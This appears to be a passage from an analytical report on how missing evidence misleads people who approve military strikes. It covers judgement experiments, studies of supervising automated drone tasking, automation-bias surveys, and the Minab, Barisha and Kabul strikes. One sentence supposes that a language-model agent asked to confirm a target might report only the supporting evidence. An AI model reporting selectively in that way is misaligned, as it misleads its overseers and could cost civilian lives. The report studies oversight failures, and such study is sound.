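The hint did not eliminate the error, so difficulty with the calculation still has some effect. That difficulty would probably have more effect on a judgement about a building. A hidden number in the number task was worth 70 on average, but a missing or blank drone pass has no such fixed value, because staff may have only a rough idea of its detection rate.

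Trust cannot be the main cause in the number task, because participants knew exactly how the computer chose. But it may partly explain how receivers responded to silent senders. A receiver would almost certainly notice that a sender had said nothing. Receivers' guesses also matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that many thought about the silence and judged it too favorably.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) considered trust as a possible cause of the fault-tree error, along with ambiguity and whether the missing causes came to mind. They tested the role of trust by varying the credibility of the story that accompanied the diagram. Researchers could do the same with target packages by telling some officers that an experienced targeting team had assembled a package and others that a trainee had, then comparing how often each group asked what was missing.

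### Would approvers do better?

In another chapter of the same book, published by the CIA (1999), Heuer argued that findings from experiments on judgement should apply to intelligence work because most of the experiments had tested experts, including doctors, stock analysts and chess masters, on realistic tasks. Heuer had also repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university.

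That argument is weaker for missing evidence. The lawsuit study used students and an artificial task, and the number puzzle was more artificial still. Heuer gave no figures for the officers and did not say which experiments they repeated. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists failure to recognise missing information among the well-documented faults in human judgement, and describes Heuer's book as an attempt to interpret such findings for analysts. Even a sound interpretation of those findings is not a test of analysts. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that Heuer's work is still widely influential, though Heuer admitted that the approach "may not be wholly satisfactory to either psychologists or intelligence analysts".

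The best direct evidence about expertise comes from the experiments with mechanics and financial professionals. The mechanics did much better than other people but still missed half of what they should have noticed. The financial professionals made the same kind of error as novices. Approvers may therefore do better than students but still overlook missing evidence, especially since their training in weapons and law may not cover how a file can mislead.

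Working with staff and lawyers helps a commander notice missing evidence only if they know or ask something different. In Enke's earlier experiments, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had received the same selected numbers, but they seldom did. A commander and a lawyer who read the same six images may likewise agree because both overlook the same missing evidence. A lawyer whose job includes asking what civilian use would look like, and whether anyone checked for it, could have the same effect as the question in the lawsuit study. An officer who has read the collection record could also have that effect.

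Real consequences might also make people more careful. Enke's participants could earn at most €18 for an estimate, while an approver's mistake may kill a family. Participants who spent longer on the number task made smaller errors, but the relationship was weak. If it were causal, someone who ignored the hidden numbers completely would need about four extra minutes per round to reach the correct answer, on a task that took 48 seconds on average. High stakes can also lead people to study the visible images more closely without thinking about the ones they were not shown.

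Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. An approver with ten minutes has longer than Enke's participants did, but faces a much harder problem, with images, intercepts, damage estimates and weapon options to review. If awkward numbers are enough to make people overlook hidden ones, a thick file could do so more easily. The participants with awkward numbers took extra time and still did worse, so a later deadline might not solve the problem unless someone also asks what is missing.

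Approvers also lack information that the participants had. Enke explained the selection rule and tested people on it, and Brenner and colleagues told students that another side existed. An approver may know neither the rule nor how many looks the package leaves out. A language-model agent assigned to confirm that a building is still a valid target might report whatever supports that view, much as Enke's computer showed numbers that agreed with the first guess. The approver would not know whether the agent had done this, or how strongly, so even one who remembered the missing looks could not correct for them as the more careful participants did.

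The missing evidence may not consistently favour one side. Enke's computer hid numbers that mostly contradicted the participant's guess, but a drone schedule that skips a building because of bad weather could miss soldiers as easily as patients. Neglecting the missing evidence then leads less to a consistent bias in favour of striking than to unjustified confidence in whatever the file shows. The closest match is the version of Enke's experiment in which numbers were hidden at random, and people neglected those numbers about as much as the selectively hidden ones. An approver who sees four images of a building taken at night might similarly assume that it looks the same by day.

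A more direct test would give officers and military lawyers realistic packages on buildings whose true use the researchers know. Some would include the full collection record, some a one-line reminder that other looks exist, and some neither. Researchers could then compare how often each group asked for another look, how sure they were, and how often they approved a strike on a civilian building. The test would also need packages on military buildings, because a reminder that made officers refuse every strike would reduce mistaken approvals without improving judgement.

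## Experiments on people who supervise automated tasking

An approver usually reads the target package after the sensors have moved on. Someone who supervises the tasking system while it runs can act earlier, for example by sending a drone to a building that the software keeps skipping. Researchers at MIT ran a series of experiments on a simulator that the US Navy helped fund, to test whether such a supervisor improves the software's choices.

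### One operator and four vehicles

In the simulator, one person supervises two search drones, a crewless boat and an armed drone. Together they must find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Software divides the work by auction. Each vehicle bids for the tasks that would add most to its own plan, and the highest bidder wins each one. The operator cannot steer a vehicle, but can request a search of an area, ask the software to fit in a task it has left out, and accept or reject each new plan. The operator also identifies every target and approves every weapon launch.

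The software keeps a map of where undiscovered targets might be. After a look that covers a fraction f of a map square, it updates the probability p that the square holds one:

new p = p × (1 − f)

A look at the whole square sets the probability to zero, and it rises again only because targets may move in from neighbouring squares. This is correct only for a sensor that never misses.

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, compared nine people who worked with an automated planner against an "obedient" operator who accepted every plan and never requested a search. The planner offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and the nine people changed about 30% of the plans. They found over 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more overall. They also searched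 up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompts came every 120 seconds. Their involvement made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile targets the vehicles destroyed.

People probably helped with searching because the planner looked only four waypoints ahead for each vehicle, to keep the calculation manageable. The operator could see the whole map, with uncertain areas shaded grey, and correct visible gaps in the search by sending a vehicle to a distant corner. Some of the targets were friendly, so better searching also found things that nobody should strike.

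But these nine were selected from the 31 people Cummings and colleagues tested. The researchers left the other 22 out of this comparison because they had ignored the planner's prompts some or all of the time and had performed worse. Generalizing from the nine without accounting for the other 22 would be selection neglect. If, for instance, the nine found 50% more targets than an operator who simply clicked "accept" and the other 22 found 20% fewer, the whole group would have done about as well as that operator. The experiment shows that some people can improve an automated search, but it doesn't show that the average supervisor does.

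The nine also played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles, which makes the result harder to apply to a military headquarters.

### Too many prompts

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) analysed both the participants who worked with the automated planner and those who resisted it. Operators who ignored its prompts and kept making their own new plans increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective. Rapid replanning in general raised workload and lowered performance, which limits how much a person can correct when the software could produce a new plan about every ten seconds.

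One remedy is to let operators choose how often the software interrupts them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could set the interval between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. In 38% of sessions, they never changed the interval. The median interval over a session stayed at 30 seconds when it started at 30 and at 45 when it started at 45, but fell to 93 when it started at 120. Shorter starting intervals led to worse performance, even though anyone could have lengthened them.

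Default priorities might be just as likely to go unchanged. If a tasking system ranks checks for civilian use near the bottom of its list by default, they may stay there in many headquarters, even though any collection manager could move them up. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied only the timing of prompts.

In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, frequent gamers were more inclined than others to trust the automated planner too much. Gamers whom the researchers had primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. The operators most willing to work with a planner may therefore need the most encouragement to doubt it.

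### Letting the operator change the objective

In those experiments the planner's objective function, the score it tries to maximise, stayed fixed. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let some operators change it during the mission. They divided 30 people, only one of whom had served in the military, into three groups. One group had a fixed objective, another could choose one of five goals at a time, and the third could choose any combination. The goals were covering new area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel.

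A goal had a weight of 1 if the operator selected it and 0.05 if not. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the software would never plan an attack without the operator's permission. Each participant did two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders changed every five minutes, and for the first ten minutes they forbade destroying anything.

| Result | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
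|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched, targets found, tracked and destroyed | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Average changes to the objective per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Accuracy on questions about the mission | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Accuracy in relabelling unknown targets | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| People who destroyed a target when orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |

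The relabelling result is the most relevant to cases where a building's use has changed. Four of the ten targets in each mission began as "unknown", and later messages identified two as friendly and two as hostile. Operators had to notice each message and correct the label. Those who could change the objective relabelled targets more accurately, perhaps because setting goals kept them more involved. Their workload did not rise measurably.

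All three forbidden attacks came from people who could select only one goal. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching made mistakes more likely. But the numbers are small, and if three offenders were placed at random among three groups of ten, all three would end up in the same group about 9% of the time.

That interface could also create gaps. When an operator chose area coverage as the goal, the vehicles ignored searches the operator had requested, so changing the goal could in effect cancel a request to look at a particular building.

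People who could tick several goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their overall results were no better. One of them complained that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making". A supervisor's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they have improved the plan.

It is also hard to say what counts as an improvement. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions. Participants produced the best plans, measured by target value and mission time, with an interface that did not let them change the objective. But they also weighed risk and distance, which that measure left out. A collection manager who diverts a drone from a launcher to check for a clinic will look worse on any score that counts only launchers.

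### What telescope operators wanted to see

The MIT participants were mostly students and other young people who learned the system in under an hour. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who test or might use MACHINA. This US Space Force prototype directs a worldwide network of telescopes to watch satellites. A user gives it an objective, such as keeping track of one satellite. The software breaks the objective into requests for particular telescopes, and a scheduler fits the requests together to maximise an adjustable score.

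The interviewees wanted to know which objectives a schedule served and why the software had chosen it. They also asked for a preview of how the schedule would run, because planned observations often failed for reasons that users could not see. One warned that the existing system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap". After such a swap, every later observation could be sharp and on time but assigned to the wrong satellite.

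Four operators from a squadron that watches for threats to satellites drew the display they wanted on a whiteboard. It was in effect a collection record that someone could read in a few seconds, with a timeline for each satellite showing completed looks in green and missed ones in red, and a window giving the weather at the telescope. They wanted alerts only for missed looks they had marked as critical, since most misses are routine. Others asked to see how often the system failed to revisit a satellite on time.

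The operators also wanted to keep control of priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. People may know about a political event or a change in the commander's intent that is not in the software's data, and one operator wanted final approval of every schedule. Several wanted the software to reach high confidence with fewer looks, which would free telescopes for other work but also lengthen the gaps between looks, which they wanted to be shown.

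These are the opinions of a handful of people, three of whom were helping to develop the system. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not test whether the display would lead to better schedules or better-placed trust. The opinions do suggest that experienced operators think about missed looks without prompting, perhaps because failed looks are a daily nuisance in their work. An approver who receives only finished images lacks that experience.

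### Evidence on automation bias

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish acting on a machine's bad advice from failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A tasking system can cause the second error when it skips a building without alerting anyone. People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people when the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles failed and crews relied on its settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly,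 but the crew rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft and could change their answer after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short briefing on a new tasking system might therefore give officers just enough knowledge to rely on it too much, although the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

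In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will simply follow the system's recommendations.

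However, the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and most finished the survey in about 12 minutes. They had studied military uses of AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that this training caused the difference. The advice came from an "algorithm", so neither survey shows how officers respond to a language model that can generate arguments for its answer and replies to their doubts. That gap would matter for sensor tasking if MACHINA's developers added a language model as an interface, which they have considered.

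Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore be less likely to catch the rare omissions of a tasking system that nearly always points sensors at the right places.

### The tasking screen and the target package

The MIT and MACHINA studies concern people who can watch and redirect the sensors, such as drone operators and collection managers. Their results do not readily apply to an approver, who normally has neither a map with grey areas nor a list of unassigned tasks. Participants in the two surveys were closer to the approver's position because they judged a finding that someone else supplied. But they only had to decide how far to believe a piece of advice, and did not have to notice that a sensor had never covered an area.

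An approver whose trust in the software is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about particular buildings. Suppose the software labels buildings correctly 95% of the time when it has looks from both day and night, and 70% of the time when it has only night looks. If four-fifths of packages contain both, the software is right 90% of the time overall. An approver who always gives it 90% confidence is calibrated on average, but overconfident by 20 percentage points about every building that drones saw only at night. To correct this, the approver needs to know which looks are missing.

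None of these experiments tests the whole path from tasking to approval. The MIT simulator comes closest, since the same person guided the search, identified the targets and approved the launches. But Clare and colleagues assumed that the sensors made no false or missed detections, and messages supplied the identities of unknown targets. The person approving a launch had also just watched the search, so no evidence could be lost in passing from one office to another.

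The researchers could change this by splitting the job between two participants. One would supervise the vehicles, and the other would approve launches from a package of images and reports without seeing the map. The simulator stores every target's true identity, so the researchers could count how many friendly targets were destroyed under each arrangement. They could also repeat the missions with the search record added to the package.

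Short experiments might miss effects that take months to develop. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020), a paper by a US Air Force major, describes a sensor that highlights unusual objects for an analyst to review. If commanders repeatedly order strikes after its reports, people may begin to treat it as a threat detector, although it still detects only unusual objects. Hart offers this as a plausible scenario without data, and a 20-minute session could not confirm it or rule it out.

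## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Reporters have reconstructed much of the Minab strike's path from intelligence collection to approval. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Bombs were already falling on Tehran, and teachers had begun calling parents to pick up their children.

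Less than two weeks later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war, though President Trump has at times blamed Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes that conclusion.

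Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London conflict-tracking group. According to AP, Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. The highest figure, 182, comes from Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. AP gives the state media's 168 as the total killed, so the figure of 182 may be a misunderstanding.

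In April, an independent officer gave the Pentagon's findings on the strike to US Central Command, which runs the war, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what is known about the decision therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

There is also no public collection record, so outsiders cannot tell when a US sensor last observed the school. The third stage of the military's standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, might have provided part of the answer. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it.

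### From naval building to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building as part of a base belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016, a fence separated the two. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

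A commercial satellite image of the school from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this information did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staff. It is not known whether the analyst also asked for the target record to be corrected, which only designated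 organisations could do under the 2016 rules.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after it was added to the database, but nobody changed the entry.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, may have had little reason to update the site's entry quickly. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had historically not been among the agency's top priorities, which included Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. When the war made the navy a leading target, the DIA still labeled the site as military. The newspaper does not say that the low priority caused the error, and as of March investigators had not established whether the agency held newer information. The newspaper compares the case with the 1999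 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

| Evidence | Date | Did it reach the people choosing targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and separate entrance | By 2016 | No sign that it did |
| Painted walls and pitch in a commercial image | 2018 | No sign that it did |
| Analyst's note | 2019 | No |
| School's website and Google Maps entry | Before the strike | No sign that it did |
| Warnings that target intelligence was old | Before the strike | Yes, according to CNN's sources |

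### Why old imagery is only part of the explanation

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. It would date from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared. If the figure is right, the image should have shown signs of a school, so its age cannot fully explain the strike. Someone may have missed the signs or never looked at that part of the image.

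Sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) support the first possibility. They say officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images. A painted sports field is hard to describe as subtle, though a reviewer working through hundreds of sites could still overlook one.

The second possibility is that staff asked about the compound as a whole when they needed to ask about each building separately. The base next door was still a base, and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to AP's analysis. If staff asked whether the compound was in military use, even a current image would have supported "yes". No published account establishes which question they asked.

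Minab therefore combines two of the failures described earlier. The target record was out of date, and newer findings were never added to it. Either a new satellite pass or a search of the tool that held the 2019 note could have corrected the record.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July that, before the strike, the target-development software carried alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was years old and that staff should verify it again. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarizes CNN's main findings. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that senior officers also received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders acted for "expediency",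 in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

On this account, the commanders knew that the intelligence was old, whether or not the target package repeated the warning, but they did not know about the school, because a warning about age does not show what may have changed.

How much the warnings should have worried commanders about any one building also depends on how many records carried them, which nobody has published. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites. If all 1,000 records carry a warning, the chance that any one building is civilian stays at 0.5%. If only the 100 oldest records carry one, and all five sites are among them, the chance for each of those 100 rises to 5%. A commander who sees the same warning on every target may stop reading it, but one who strikes all 1,000 should still expect to hit five civilian sites.

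The gap appears to have been correctable. Commanders with authority to approve the strikes could presumably have held a target back or asked for a new image. No account reports a shortage of sensors, and the sky over Minab was clear that morning. Even without a new image, staff could have found the school with a web browser.

It is harder to judge whether analysts had enough time to check the targets. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update all the information before the attack began, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a basic check of a recent image and a public map took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. The DIA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at US commands, according to The New York Times. Those analysts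 had other work, and a ten-minute check would not reveal a clinic in an unmarked house, though a playground is much easier to spot.

The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war. Delay would have been a military disadvantage, since crews and equipment could leave a base once bombing began elsewhere. But the buildings would have stayed in place, and commanders could have left the targets with the oldest records for the second day. If CNN's sources are right, this gap was visible and correctable, and commanders chose not to correct it.

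### The checks that should have caught it

When the DIA's data on a target is old, US intelligence officers are expected to update it with newer imagery. Albergotti's sources described a further human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The accounts of Minab mention no age at which a record automatically becomes unusable, so the decision to recheck seems to have rested on judgement.

The last review had another weakness. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally request a computer comparison of old and new images, but without that comparison, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to notice anything odd. Military experts told Albergotti they did not know whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

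It is also unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The military had also cut back its civilian-harm teams, which might have asked about civilians, and nobody from these teams reviewed Minab. Michigan Public (2026) explains that the teams work with commanders to confirm that targets are military, and help draw up lists of protected sites. Torpey reports that they had lost about 90% of their staff across the department, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person spending ten minutes on each target would need about 21 working days to check 1,000 targets.

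The no-strike list offered little protection either. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts had stopped the office's work on updating it.

### The dispute over AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed a kind of human error common in war. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed human error, by the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search would have found the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the institution responsible.

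According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the targeting software made by Palantir. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is not clear why.

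Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but not that it would have caught this error.

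The March and September accounts can both be true. People may have entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, and others may then have let it through because they assumed the software would flag the error. The September sources could draw on a nearly finished investigation, but they are anonymous, and officials at Central Command have as much reason to blame a contractor's software as the contractor has to blame the government's data.

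Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are somewhat at odds. If the target-development software displayed warnings, it is unclear why Maven's users were still waiting for one. The people who saw the warnings may not have been the people using Maven, or the warnings may have appeared in one system and not the other. In the second case, a user who saw no alert in Maven could have assumed that the record was current. Nobody has confirmed either explanation, but the findings should settle the question if they are ever released.

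AI may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for confirmation. The time saved seems to have gone into striking more targets, though it could in principle have gone into more checking.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less certain. The Decoder says Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. CBS News could not verify whether anyone used Claude in the Minab strike.

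No public evidence shows that an AI system tasked sensors or otherwise changed where they looked in this case. Lyngaas reports for CNN that tools such as Claude sifted satellite and signals data to flag potential targets in Iran, which means they searched data that sensors had already collected. The Minab strike is evidence of how human priorities and an old record can shape what an approver sees, and of how people use targeting software, rather than of a failure in automated tasking.

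### Would a tasking system have ordered a new look?

A tasking system that inherited the DIA's priorities might well not have directed a sensor to observe the building again. If it treated the database's label as certain, it would have given a new observation a score of zero.

A better program would lower its confidence over time. Suppose it used a 5% chance each year that a building leaves military use. If the building went unchecked from 2013 to 2026, the program would put the chance of continued military use at about 51%. A perfect look would then gain almost one bit of information. But with a priority weight of 1, that look would score about 1, while the missile launcher in the two-site example scored 5.3 on every pass.

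A satellite might still have photographed the building. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, one of the most closely watched waterways in the world, and a satellite passing over the strait could photograph the town with little extra effort. Even if one did, it is possible that no one examined that part of the image.

The answer changes if the system responds to the strike list. Once planners nominated the building, a mistake about it could kill children within days. A program that scored looks by decision value should then have given the building a much higher priority, if someone had assigned that harm a realistic value. Sensor capacity would probably not have been the main obstacle. The NRO's new satellites averaged about 1,100 collections a day in 2025, so photographing each of the 1,000 first-day targets once would take about a day's output, although only some of those satellites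 would pass over Iran on a given day.

But ordering a new image would have been easier than making sure it was used. According to The New Arab, a separate surveillance tool had already detected the changes at the school, but its findings never reached the target database. Findings from a new image might not have reached it either. To prevent the strike, a person or system would have had to compare the image with the record, check this building specifically rather than the base as a whole, and report the result to people who could remove the building from the target list.

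Software that looks for change could also have missed the school, depending on which images it compared. The walls and playground markings were there by 2018, so a program that compared each new image with others from the previous few years would have found little change. It would have had to compare the new image with one from when the building was still part of the base.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. For Minab, the check would have been cheaper than a satellite pass and quite possibly more useful, because a map entry gives a building's name. It would work less well in places with few online records.

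Somebody would have to ask for such a check, and Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request AI features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster.

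## Strikes made under close surveillance: Barisha, Kabul and the US casualty files

The target record at Minab was years old, but in Barisha, Syria, in 2019 and in Kabul in 2021, US forces had a live view of the vehicle they were about to hit. The United States has admitted that it misjudged the people in Kabul. It has not admitted this about Barisha, although most of the published evidence suggests that it misjudged the people there too.

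### What anyone had seen of the van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. A few hundred metres away, two friends were driving Barakat Ahmad Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Fire from the air hit their van, then hit the men again as they fled. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right hand. The military has withheld the type of aircraft involved, but a former Pentagon official told NPR (2019) that the damage appeared to come from the kind of rockets US helicopters fire.

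The claim that AI played a part became public only in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that US forces had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound when Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi credits the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson with disclosing Maven's role in her book *Project Maven*.

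In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that Maven began to pick up people whom human screeners had missed on the video. A Lawfare review of her book mentions a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes, but adds that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

In Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. But detection is near the bottom of the British scale of findings described earlier, and it does not establish who was inside.

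The fullest account of what troops saw comes from the military's report of June 2020. NPR sued for a redacted copy and analysed it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (NPR, 2023). At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments before. It turned towards the compound, with US soldiers about 344 metres ahead. Troops watched it drive 165 metres and did not try to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, and then the van was hit.

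At 15 miles per hour, the van would have covered those 165 metres in about 25 seconds. NPR calculates that the driver, on an unlit road, would have had two or three seconds to react to the warning shots. Neither NPR nor Shabibi describes any observation of the van before 11:26. It is unclear how Maven's alert fits with the military's report, which credits troops with seeing the van. The alert may have prompted them to look, but nobody has published the sequence of events.

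If Shabibi is right about where the sensors were pointing, that also affected how suspicious the van looked. They could detect a vehicle only once it was near the raid, so being near the raid did little to distinguish fighters from people driving home, whose shortest route went through the village. A sensor that had followed the van from the olive press would have given the commander an innocent explanation to consider.

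The driver's failure to stop was weak evidence too. Airwars (2023) describes US-led aircraft firing warning rockets over fuel truck drivers in Syria in 2016. The warnings rarely worked. Some drivers swerved, while others got out, waited briefly and went back to their trucks.

The commander had reason to worry. There had just been fighting at the junction, and at 15 miles per hour the van would have reached the soldiers in less than a minute. The gap was visible in the sense used earlier, because anyone on the scene knew that the van had only just appeared, but there was little time to correct it.

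### How the military rejected the claim

Days after the raid, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said the van had "displayed hostile intent". The 2020 report reached the same conclusion, mainly because the men had not heeded the warning fire. Central Command later told NPR it had found the allegations "not credible".

Other parts of the military's case had weakened by then. A pilot had taken secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. An early claim that someone had fired from the van also proved wrong. The report's analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported that. Central Command found no record that anyone wrote the annex.

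The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat, but they objected that photographs of the scene lacked metadata, the embedded details of when and where they were taken. According to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, whose author works for Airwars, the military had not raised metadata in any of the 93 earlier requests for information that Airwars checked. Social media companies usually strip metadata from images, so this standard would exclude most photographs that reach investigators from a war zone.

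In 2024 Central Command told NPR that a second review would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

### Eight hours behind one car in Kabul

The Kabul strike on 29 August 2021 followed much longer surveillance. Three days earlier, during the US evacuation, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Intelligence suggested that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was about to attack again, probably using a white Toyota Corolla, and that its planners were using a particular compound in the city.

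In a transcript published by U.S. Central Command (2021), McKenzie says that as many as six Reaper drones watched the compound that morning. A white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, arrived at 8:52, and the drones followed it for the rest of the day. "We selected this car based on its movement at a targeted area of interest", McKenzie said.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike team read it | What emerged later |
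|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla stops at the watched compound and two men collect a bag | A link to the expected attack | Ahmadi was running errands for work |
| 9:35 a.m. | The men enter another compound | Not stated | It contained an aid organisation's office |
| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot | Explosives | Such loading was typical of Ahmadi's working day, when he collected water |
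| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport | A threat that could reach the airport within moments | It was Ahmadi's home |
| 4:51–4:53 p.m. | A man approaches the car | An accomplice | The strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians |
| After 4:53 p.m. | A large fireball | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

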